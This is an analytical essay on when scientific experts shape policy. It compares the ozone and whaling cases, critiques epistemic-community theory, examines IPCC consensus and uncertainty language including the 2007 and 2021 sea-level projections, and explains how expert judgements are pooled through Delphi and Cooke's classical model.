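DuPont had a commercial motive to accept limits on CFCs, but that motive does not explain when it did so. In 1980 CFCs were already a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet that year it helped to found an industry group to resist further controls. It changed its position in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole and when new domestic regulation looked likely. In June of that year two of its staff, the chemical physicist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, ran models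 like those in a recent report by the World Meteorological Organization. They found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

Haas could reasonably cite this episode as evidence for his view. McFarland used the same tests of validity as scientists outside the company, and he reached a conclusion that his employer had resisted for years. The events of March 1988 also support Haas. Early that month DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel's report was published, the company announced a complete phase-out. The price of substitutes probably changed little in those three weeks. Commercial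 interest still affected the pace, because DuPont preferred a transition of 20 or 30 years when the EPA wanted 10.

Neither account fully explains how the ozone hole could affect a treaty when nobody understood it and the delegates had set it aside. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, looks for the answer in how people framed scientific knowledge. She gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", who translated research for officials and chose which questions to put to them. For example, they compared policies by how much chlorine each would leave in the atmosphere. Forecasts of ozone loss depended on models that scientists still disputed, but chlorine levels could be calculated from emissions and the chemicals' atmospheric lifetimes alone. People who disagreed about the forecasts could therefore still see that chlorine would keep building up.

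The word "hole" was another such frame. Grundmann notes that people had previously spoken of a possible future "thinning" of the ozone layer. "Hole" sounds more like a puncture than gradual wear, and the coloured satellite images of the hole were easy to print. Litfin's account fits the events of 1987 better than the simple story that scientists discovered the truth and governments acted on it. But framing cannot be the whole explanation, since the chlorine arithmetic would have had little influence if chlorine had turned out not to destroy ozone. The three accounts seem to explain different parts of the outcome: the science showed there was a danger, the framing let governments act before they fully understood it, and the prospect of selling substitutes removed the most powerful opponent.

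### Whaling, where the experts lost

Governments had given the cetologists, or whale biologists, a permanent advisory role, an advantage the ozone scientists lacked at first. In 1946 the whaling countries agreed to set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which acquired a Scientific Committee to advise it on catches. The cetologists also had an ally in Remington Kellogg, a fellow cetologist who represented the United States at the IWC from 1949 into the late 1960s.

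This access achieved little for almost two decades. The IWC set one quota for the whole Antarctic in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. Crews therefore had no reason to spare rare blue whales, and they had an incentive to hurry because the season closed once the fleets' combined catch reached the quota. The Scientific Committee could not say with confidence how low the quota should be. The fisheries scientist John Gulland recalled that almost nobody was doing quantitative studies of whale stocks in 1955 (cited in a note in Peterson, 1992, *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*). The industry's managers could treat doubts about the numbers as a reason to continue as before. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) describes the result as the depletion of one species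 after another.

Peterson finds that the cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. By then the IWC had brought in outside specialists in population mathematics, including Gulland. Whalers had also begun to miss their quotas because too few whales were left, and several companies had quit the Antarctic. The cetologists gained influence after their methods had improved and the industry had weakened, but whalers had already done much of the damage to whale populations.

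Their main success was the management procedure that the IWC adopted in 1974, which set catches separately for each stock. It was based on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a population can replace year after year. The IWC assumed that a whale stock would give this yield at about 60 per cent of its original size, and it banned hunting of any stock more than a tenth below that level. A stock that once numbered 100,000 would be fully protected below 54,000. The procedure required estimates of how many whales there had been, how many were left and how fast they bred, and the committee's members often could not agree on them.

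By then, environmental groups had shifted the debate to whether people should kill whales at all, which scientists could not settle by estimating sustainable catches. The groups also worked to bring countries without whaling industries into the IWC, where each member had one vote. The United States, which had become the most powerful defender of whales, could reduce access to its fishing grounds for countries that undermined IWC decisions. In July 1982 the IWC voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial quotas at zero from the 1985–86 season. The Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket moratorium, and some of its members thought that certain stocks, such as Antarctic minke whales, could support a catch.

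Peterson judged that the cetologists still had enough influence to rule out the most extreme options, both for killing whales in the 1940s and 1950s and for preserving them later. The wording of the moratorium gives some support to this view. It set quotas at zero pending a comprehensive scientific assessment, which the IWC was to complete by 1990, and did not outlaw whaling permanently.

The Scientific Committee then developed a much better procedure than the 1974 one. It set catch limits using only past catches and estimates of current numbers, and set the limit at zero for heavily depleted stocks. Before recommending it, the committee's members tested it on simulated whale populations over a hundred years. They included biased surveys, false catch records and sudden die-offs in the tests, and kept a method that protected the whales even when its assumptions were wrong. The committee could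 therefore give useful advice without first settling how many whales there were or how fast they bred.

Governments were slow to accept the procedure. In 1993 the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest at how they had treated the committee's unanimous advice. *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, records that the IWC provisionally accepted the procedure on 27 May 1994, the day after it created a whale sanctuary around Antarctica. But members also wanted rules on inspection and enforcement before allowing any catch, and they never agreed on them. The IWC has not used the procedure to set a commercial quota, although Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, adopted a version of the procedure for its own hunt.

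The Scientific Committee had been working with bad data, so this was not simply a case of politics overriding science. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed many of their kills, and later research put the concealed total at around 180,000 whales over three decades. Most of these kills happened before 1982, but hiding them corrupted the catch histories used to estimate the original stocks. Environmentalists who distrusted the whalers' figures were right, whatever one thinks of their broader case. A moratorium was a crude policy, but it did not depend on honest reports from the industry.

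### When experts change policy

The ozone and whaling cases, together with arms control and recombinant DNA, suggest six conditions under which experts influence policy. Most of the six appear in some form in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), a review of two decades of research on the question.

Leaders must feel uncertain before experts can influence them, and that feeling often follows a shock. Ignorance alone is not enough, since officials were ignorant about the stratosphere in 1983 and did nothing. Experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming result, as Farman did.

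Experts also need access to people who can make the decision, but access alone is not enough. The cetologists had it in the 1950s, through Kellogg and a standing committee, and still did not prevail.

Cross places most weight on a group's internal cohesion. She argues that shared training, frequent contact and professional standards help its members present a united position, which governments take more seriously. Haas similarly argues that when experts divide into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds, which is roughly what happened with whaling. But Cross also writes that strong social bonds can help a group overcome disagreements about substance and so become more persuasive. Agreement reached in this way is weaker evidence that the group is right.

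Experts influence how a debate begins more than how it ends. According to studies that Cross reviews, experts are most influential while the costs of change are still unclear and governments have not yet fixed their positions. In one case from 1992, specialists persuaded governments to treat services such as banking as a form of trade, which diplomats had not previously done. Once governments had accepted the idea, the specialists' influence faded.

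Expert influence requires organised opposition to be weak, or at least divided. DuPont's change of position separated it from the European producers, who feared that the Americans had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance one of "the green and the greedy", and suggest that governments look for firms that stand to gain from a rule. The cetologists faced a strong opponent before 1965 and a different one after 1975.

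The last condition is a workable remedy. Once the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, the case for phasing out CFCs became much stronger. Without a remedy, a minister who is warned of a problem has no solution to announce. Parson has argued that the protocol's technical panels mattered for this reason, since they brought in engineers from the industries that used CFCs to work out which uses those industries could give up and when.

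These conditions mostly describe the experts' situation. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues described the qualities that expert advice must have. It should be salient (relevant to a decision someone has to make), credible (its evidence and arguments meet scientific standards) and legitimate (the people affected believe the process was fair and took account of their interests). These qualities can conflict. Bringing in a company's engineers may make advice more salient and legitimate to the industry but less credible to environmentalists. The new whaling procedure was highly credible but almost useless to governments that no longer wanted any whaling.

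Haas took up similar ideas in *When does power listen to truth?* (2004), where he advised scientists to reach a consensus in isolation from politics before presenting it to governments. Isolation may protect a finding's credibility, but someone still has to draw attention to it. The ozone case does not fit Haas's advice well. Rowland went on lecture tours, spoke to journalists and called for bans while the science was still in dispute. Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, told Grundmann that this was no way to do science, but conceded that Rowland was probably right and that without such campaigning the public and politicians might never have taken the issue seriously.

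### Objections to the theory

The most damaging criticism is that scholars have tended to study episodes in which experts got what they wanted and then ask what the experts had in common. Suppose that 40 expert groups tried to change policy and 10 succeeded. If 8 of the 10 successful groups and 24 of the 30 unsuccessful ones were cohesive, the rate is 80 per cent in both, and cohesion made no difference. A scholar who looked only at the successes could wrongly conclude that it did. Nobody has a list of all the expert groups that have tried to change policy. Anthony Zito, who studied the experts behind Europe's acid rain policy, admitted that he had deliberately picked an easy test.

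Defenders can point out that the original research did include failures and partial failures. Peterson's study of whaling is one. Haas presents another, a study of the economists who planned the post-war monetary system, as a limiting case because their agreement mattered only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. The researchers also compared countries with and without active expert communities. These comparisons help, but the countries differed in other ways. Britain, for example, resisted CFC controls for longer than the United States, and it had both fewer campaigning scientists and a large chemical company that still sold CFCs for aerosols.

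A related objection is that researchers cannot separate expert influence from interest. In Dunlop's account of the debate, James Sebenius argued that experts win by bargaining, expanding a natural coalition of people who share their beliefs until it is large enough to prevail. If so, the ozone scientists succeeded because they found allies, and their knowledge was only one of the things that held the alliance together. Ronald Krebs went further and asked whether experts might simply be pursuing their own professional interests, which for ozone scientists would include the grants that alarm about ozone brings in.

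Cross answers such criticisms by treating influence as a matter of degree. In Cross's view, researchers should look at how strong the opposition was and how costly the change, then trace who persuaded whom. For example, the dates of DuPont's decisions suggest that the science played a real but limited role. The charge of self-interest is weaker in this case, because McFarland, who worked for the largest CFC manufacturer, reached much the same conclusion as the scientists who depended on public grants.

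Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, has challenged a more basic part of the theory, Haas's description of experts who first agree on the facts and then carry them to governments. She argues that societies produce knowledge and political order together, so a decision about what counts as adequate evidence is also a decision about who has authority and who must bear the burden of proof. Much of Grundmann's account of ozone supports her. Scientists who testified in the 1970s could not avoid saying how much evidence was enough, or how to weigh jobs against skin cancer. Rowland told a congressional committee that it should give economic disruption minimal weight compared with possible harm to the environment, which is a defensible view but not one that follows from chemistry.

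Dunlop adds that experts may refine a shared position before outsiders know a consensus exists, partly to gain access to decision makers. If so, the consensus presented to officials results from earlier political choices as well as research.

The best reply to Jasanoff is that she is right about much of this, but that values determined how much proof Congress demanded, not what the aircraft measured over Antarctica in 1987. A different result would have embarrassed Rowland and his allies. Whaling was much the same. The dispute over whether to kill whales was about values, but the fleets had run short of whales regardless. Jasanoff's argument is therefore a good reason to ask who chose the question and the standard of proof, but not to dismiss the answers.

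The six conditions leave out the support of powerful states. Haas and Haas (1995) argue in *Learning to Learn* that international organisations adopt experts' ideas only when a coalition of powerful states supports them, and that even then the agreement rarely lasts long outside the group that began it. The United States supported the outcome in all four cases, including the whaling moratorium, so we cannot learn from these cases what experts achieve without such support.

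### The four cases compared

The scores below are judgements, and knowing how each case ended made them easier to reach. The whaling column refers to the cetologists in 1982. Four cases are too few to weigh six conditions against each other, but access looks less decisive than one might expect, since the cetologists had it and still lost. Whaling differs most clearly from the other three cases in the timing of the advice and the strength of the opposition.

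| Condition | Arms control | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt uncertainty or a shock | Met: leaders had no experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons | Partly met: scientists raised the alarm, but no accident had occurred | Met: the hole appeared and no model had predicted it | Partly met: stock sizes were uncertain, but many governments now saw an ethical question |
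| Access to decision makers | Met: strategists and scientists took posts in Washington, and Soviet scientists could reach their leaders | Met: the NIH funded the research and wrote the rules | Met: senior American officials worked closely with the scientists | Met: the IWC had its own Scientific Committee |
| Internal cohesion | Partly met: experts agreed on the value of secure retaliation but split over Safeguard | Partly met: most participants endorsed the Asilomar statement, after sharp disputes | Met: most agreed on the need for cuts, though not on the cause of the hole until late 1987 | Not met: members disagreed about stock estimates and catches |
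| Timing | Met: the theory was ready years before the talks began in 1969 | Met: scientists acted before an industry had formed | Met: the hole appeared when governments had a convention but no controls | Not met: good methods arrived after whalers had depleted the largest species |
| Weak organised opposition | Partly met: Safeguard had strong supporters, but its cost worried Congress | Met: few companies yet had a stake in the technique | Partly met: industry resisted for 12 years, until DuPont changed its position | Not met: environmental groups and their allies had the votes |
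| A workable remedy | Met: each side could count the other's silos and large radars by satellite | Met: laboratories could combine physical containment with weakened bacteria | Met: industry could develop substitutes within about five years | Partly met: quotas for each stock were possible but needed data that the committee lacked |

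## Climate assessment and negotiated consensus, 1988 to the 2020s

The whale biologists gave unanimous advice in the early 1990s, and governments mostly did not use it. Climate scientists work under rules that tie governments more closely to the result. In 1988 two United Nations agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its members are governments, and scientists write its reports. These reports are scientific assessments, which are formal reviews of existing research written for governments that do not make policy. Governments review the summary of each report line by line, and a sentence normally stays in only if none of them objects.

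### From research to an agreed text

Governments decide whether to produce a report, hold a meeting to plan its scope, and then approve an outline of chapter titles and topics. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval*, which draws on years of observing IPCC meetings, that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" even in an outline, to divert attention from the main causes of warming. Governments and scientific organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau that the governments elect chooses among them. The authors divide into three working groups, on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit emissions.

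Any expert who registers can comment on the first draft. Experts and governments both review the second draft, and governments then comment on a final draft of the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its sixth assessment, which came out between 2021 and 2023. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the finished report. Readers can therefore check how the authors responded to an objection, which is unusual for a negotiated text.

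Delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week, to approve the summary sentence by sentence. The authors judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying chapters. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they talk to the authors in a corner of the room. If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a separate group led by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If the talks fail, governments can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

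The authors also have some power, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a finding without the authors' consent. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, and became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. But that year governments also resisted a graph of emissions by countries' income group, because it touched on the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. De Pryck recounts that authors later suggested the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

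Only the summary goes through this process. Governments give the long chapters behind it a weaker endorsement called acceptance, agreeing that they are comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating the wording (IPCC 2024). Authors sometimes edit a chapter afterwards to match the summary. An IPCC list of such edits to the 2021 chapter on sea level includes narrowing a statement of low confidence in models of Antarctic sea ice. These edits can be mistaken for misconduct. In 1996 critics accused Benjamin Santer, lead author for a chapter on the causes of warming, of corrupting the review process after he revised the chapter to reflect comments and fit the approved summary.

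### What "likely" means

IPCC authors use calibrated language, meaning words tied to fixed ranges of probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the version that IPCC authors still used in 2021.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
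| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" sets a minimum probability and can describe an outcome with a 70 or a 99 per cent chance.

A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", expresses confidence. Authors choose a level by considering how much good evidence they have, how consistent it is, and how far experts agree. Confidence differs from probability. Authors should have very high confidence in a one-in-six chance if it refers to a fair die, but low confidence if it comes from a single untested model. The confidence scale therefore lets authors signal deep uncertainty even when they can produce a number. It also gives readers more to keep track of, and Future Earth's *Medium confusion*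 says the scales for evidence, agreement, confidence and probability sometimes confuse them.

The IPCC's statements on human influence show how this language was used. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, governments agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", after a long argument over the word "discernible". The 2001 report called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The 2007 report raised this to "very likely", and the 2013 report called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Between 2001 and 2013, the maximum chance of error allowed by the wording fell from about one in three to one in twenty.

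In *Climate Change 2021*, Allan, Arias and colleagues wrote that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The word is not on the scale, because authors may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The claim is narrower than it sounds, since it does not give the human share of the warming. Elsewhere, the summary gives a best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming by the 2010s, almost exactly the 1.06°C observed.

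Readers do not necessarily interpret these words as intended. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the percentages printed beside the words. Most people's answers were too close to 50 per cent. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10. Their answers also varied with their existing views on climate change. The table helped little, but printing the numbers in the sentence brought answers closer to the intended ranges.

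Budescu and colleagues repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and reported the results in 2014. Roughly a quarter of answers fell in the intended range when readers could consult the table, compared with about two-fifths when the numbers were in the sentence itself. That is a useful gain for a small change, although most answers were still wrong. The 2021 summary nevertheless kept the percentages in a footnote.

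*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that professionals would do better than these volunteers, who were members of the public reading isolated sentences. The IPCC's 2013 sea-level authors meant their "likely" range to have about a one-third chance of being wrong. Of five regional assessments that relied on their figures without an IPCC author's help, four treated the range as 90 per cent certain, and none treated it as intended. If errors are equally likely on either side, the intended chance of the sea rising above the range was about 17 per cent, but a planner relying on one of those four assessments would have put it at 5 per cent.

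### The ice missing from the 2007 projections

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the end of the twenty-first, depending on emissions. The projection included the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers, and changes in snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets, but left out future rapid changes in how fast ice flows into the sea.

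Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves at its edges hold back the glaciers behind them. If warm water or air weakens a shelf, the glaciers can speed up and discharge more ice. Scientists had suspected this danger since the 1970s. In 2002 a large shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, and the glaciers behind it accelerated. The ice-sheet models of the time could not account for such changes, so scientists had no agreed model from which to calculate a range for future ice loss.

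The reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001 had also left rapid ice flow out of their tables, but they had reassured readers by describing a large Antarctic contribution within the century as "unlikely", of "low" likelihood and "very unlikely", as Kopp and colleagues quote them. The 2007 report withdrew this reassurance and stated that the likelihood could not be assessed. It calculated that ice discharge might add up to 0.17 metres if it grew as the world warmed, which would have raised the top of the range to 0.76 metres, but it left this amount out of the totals. The summary noted the omission in a column heading and warned in the text that larger values were possible.

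The new upper figure was 0.59 metres, down from 0.88 in the 2001 report, even though there was now more reason to worry about the ice. Part of the drop came from a difference in what the two ranges covered, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the lower figure for good news.

Some people called it courageous to refuse to give a likely range that the science could not support, while others said that including some ice processes and not others would confuse readers. Both views seem right, because the scientists were honest about their ignorance, but officials tend to plan from the numbers in a table and may never read the warning beside it. More careful users did notice the warning, and British scientists preparing a national assessment in 2009 added a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning.

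### How consensus can hide extremes

*The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by the IPCC author Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, accepted that the IPCC had needed consensus in its early years to establish that humans were changing the climate. With that largely done, it argued, governments also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus text might leave out or play down. Such a text tends to omit outcomes that some experts fear and others doubt, because its authors can all agree only on the middle of the range.

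Suppose ten authors estimate the chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre this century. Eight put it at 2 per cent, and two who study ice shelves put it at 30 per cent. The average is 7.6 per cent, nearly four times what most of them believe. All ten could agree that the processes in current models will raise the sea by 0.2 to 0.6 metres. That statement might well be true, but an engineer designing a flood barrier would learn nothing from it about the risk of a much larger rise or the authors' disagreement.

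Writing in a group may make this worse. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stick too closely to earlier ones. They suggested that each author write down a judgement before the discussion begins.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues made the stronger claim that scientists lean towards less alarming estimates, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They traced it to professional norms such as restraint and dispassion, which make a dramatic finding seem less scientific. Their examples included Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice. This could happen without any pressure from governments. A scientist may also suffer more for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for missing one that everyone else missed too.

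The evidence for a general bias is suggestive but thin. Brysse and colleagues chose their cases knowing how the predictions had turned out, and they acknowledged that scientists had sometimes predicted too much change. The best-known error in the 2007 assessment was a gross overstatement, a warning that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The sea-level record is mixed. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, observed that the IPCC had raised its projections for 2100 again, but the top of the likely range under very high emissions was about 1 metre in 2021, slightly lower than the 1.1 metres in a special report two years earlier. Oppenheimer's argument is stronger, because a rule that everyone must agree is enough to remove a minority's worst case even if no individual scientist is biased.

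### The high-end scenario of 2021

The 2021 report showed the disagreement over sea level by presenting four probability distributions for 2100 under very high emissions, each using a different method to project changes in the ice sheets. Two came from comparisons of many ice-sheet models. A third used a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the ice shelves in front of them have gone. The fourth came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts give numerical judgements and state how uncertain they are.

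The assessment combined the distributions without averaging them. Its range runs from the lowest of the 17th percentiles to the highest of the 83rd percentiles. If one method gives 0.5 to 0.8 metres between those percentiles and another gives 0.6 to 1.0, the combined range is 0.5 to 1.0 metres. Each method puts at least 66 per cent of its probability inside that range, so people who prefer different methods can all call it likely. The range also widens as the methods diverge, which makes the disagreement visible.

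The two sets of model comparisons alone gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence. Adding the other two methods gave a much higher upper end, with low confidence. Allan and colleagues included both results in the summary and wrote that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". Governments approved that sentence, so a negotiated text can include an extreme possibility if its writers have a way to label its uncertainty.

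The chapter gives these broader ranges only for low and very high emissions, because research on the cases between them was lacking. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom wrote the chapter, call this a notable gap, since current policies put the world between those two cases. In 2022 American federal agencies used the report to cut the highest scenario in their planning guidance from 2.5 metres to 2.0. Discussing extremes openly can therefore lower the worst case that planners use as well as raise it.

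### The case for consensus

Defenders of the IPCC's method usually make the political argument that a delegation that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it in treaty negotiations a few months later. Line-by-line scrutiny also often makes sentences clearer. Some governments agreed against their own interest, which makes the agreement better evidence. Saudi Arabia had spent years pressing the IPCC to stress the remaining doubts about human influence on the climate, yet in 2021 it accepted the word "unequivocal" to describe that influence.

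Authors also had good reason to fear that critics would use their doubts against them. In the 1990s the United States joined Saudi Arabia in emphasising uncertainty, an emphasis that De Pryck links to attempts to delay action. A report full of minority views might have helped governments that wanted an excuse to wait.

These arguments are persuasive for well-established findings, such as the cause of warming. They are less persuasive for the worst cases, because a government that wants to prepare for them needs to know what a minority of qualified experts fear and why. Approval also binds governments less than its defenders hope. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that it was not endorsing the report's findings. Later that year the country joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome"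 the report.

### Treaties without deep cuts

Governments signed a framework treaty on climate in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding emissions limits for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement in 2015, under which each country sets its own target. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, links the IPCC's reports closely to these agreements and recommends that AI researchers learn from its methods.

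Even so, the world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990. Between 2001 and 2013, annual emissions grew by more than a third while the IPCC's finding on human influence went from "likely" to "extremely likely". Doubt about the cause of warming was evidently not the main obstacle to cutting emissions.

Cost mattered more, because fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were made by a few companies with substitutes in reach. The losers from a fossil fuel phase-out would include whole regions and several national governments. Oil, coal and car companies organised early, forming the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spending heavily to oppose binding limits. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would spare developing countries from new commitments or seriously harm the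 American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Climate scientists largely agreed with one another and had access to governments, but they lacked most of the other conditions that had helped the ozone scientists.

The IPCC's consensus could not settle who should pay for cutting emissions, but that does not make the scientists' effort a failure. Emissions in the European Union have fallen by more than a third since 1990, and subsidies that governments introduced partly for climate reasons helped make solar power cheap. Nobody knows how high emissions would have gone without the IPCC.

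Governments also disagree about when the IPCC should deliver its reports. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress every five years, and the second of these "global stocktakes" ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three working group reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). These countries argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part.

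Both sides have a valid point. Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that favours rapid cuts, maintains that countries with fossil fuel interests tried to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the first stocktake, which makes their stated concern for rigour harder to believe. But the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would give them less than three years. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four possible schedules and notes that the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028. Even on the two fastest schedules, only the report on physical science would be ready before then.

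An IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable for AR7, and it also failed to settle the IPCC's budget. Governments agreed on the 2027 budget early on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, who called the IPCC's upbeat account of the outcome "misleading" because work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

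The delay alone may settle the matter. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had told Carbon Brief in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. A full cycle already takes six or seven years, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) contrasts with the annual reports that the United Nations expects from its new panel on AI. The rules that give every government a stake in the IPCC's findings also let a few governments delay the next reports until after the decisions those reports were meant to inform.

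## Pooling the judgements of experts who disagree, from the 1950s

IPCC authors and government delegates argue over a sentence until nobody objects. A quicker way to get advice from a divided group is to ask each expert for a number and combine the numbers by a rule. Nobody has to give up a view, but the result depends on the rule, whose numbers are included, and how the experts formed their views.

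### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, among them Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, in two or more rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator tells them how the group answered, often with some of the reasons, so that they can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one, and for anyone to change their mind without embarrassment.

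In an early trial of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which figure was right. The experts may have corrected one another's mistakes, or they may have moved towards the middle because they could see where it was. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of group decisions, warns that social influence can amplify errors that people already share. A Delphi report should therefore include the first-round answers, which show how far apart the experts were before they learned what the others thought.

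### Cooke's method

In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, began testing experts before combining their answers. Experts answer the questions that matter to the decision and a set of test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) suggests asking about official figures due out shortly after the interviews. The expert elicitation in the IPCC's 2021 sea-level chapter came from a study that used Cooke's method.

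For each question, an expert gives three values that they judge the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which over many questions should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with an even spread over the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff usually get no weight.

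The following example has ten test questions and a cutoff of 0.05. Most of the scores for A and B come from Hanea and Nane's illustrations.

| | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% |
| Expert B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Expert C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

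To get A's calibration score, the analyst takes the share of answers in each interval and multiplies it by the logarithm of that share divided by the expected share. The analyst then adds up the four results and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. This gives 20 × (2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)), or 0.89. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83 per cent of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C gets no weight.

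Suppose the government wants to know what percentage of hospitals would lose power in a certain kind of attack. A's three values are 30, 50 and 70, and B's are 5, 15 and 25. The weighted combination has a median of about 25 and a 90 per cent range from about 6 to 69. That range is wider than either expert's own, which seems right when two good judges disagree.

The calibration scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane compare two experts with identical 90 per cent ranges who scored 0.83 and 0.39. The lower scorer had guessed four answers exactly, and the method counts an exact guess as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above about 0.05, yet the experts' weights depend on those differences.

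In studies from before 2006, 73 per cent of 322 experts scored below 0.05, but such low scores can also exaggerate an expert's failings. Test questions often concern the same quantity in several places or years, so one surprise can count against an expert many times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed under the usual score, when only 5 per cent should have.

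### Do the weights beat a simple average?

In an early comparison, Cooke and a colleague found that his weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula on the same questions that had set the weights. When Robert Clemen tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights, it beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

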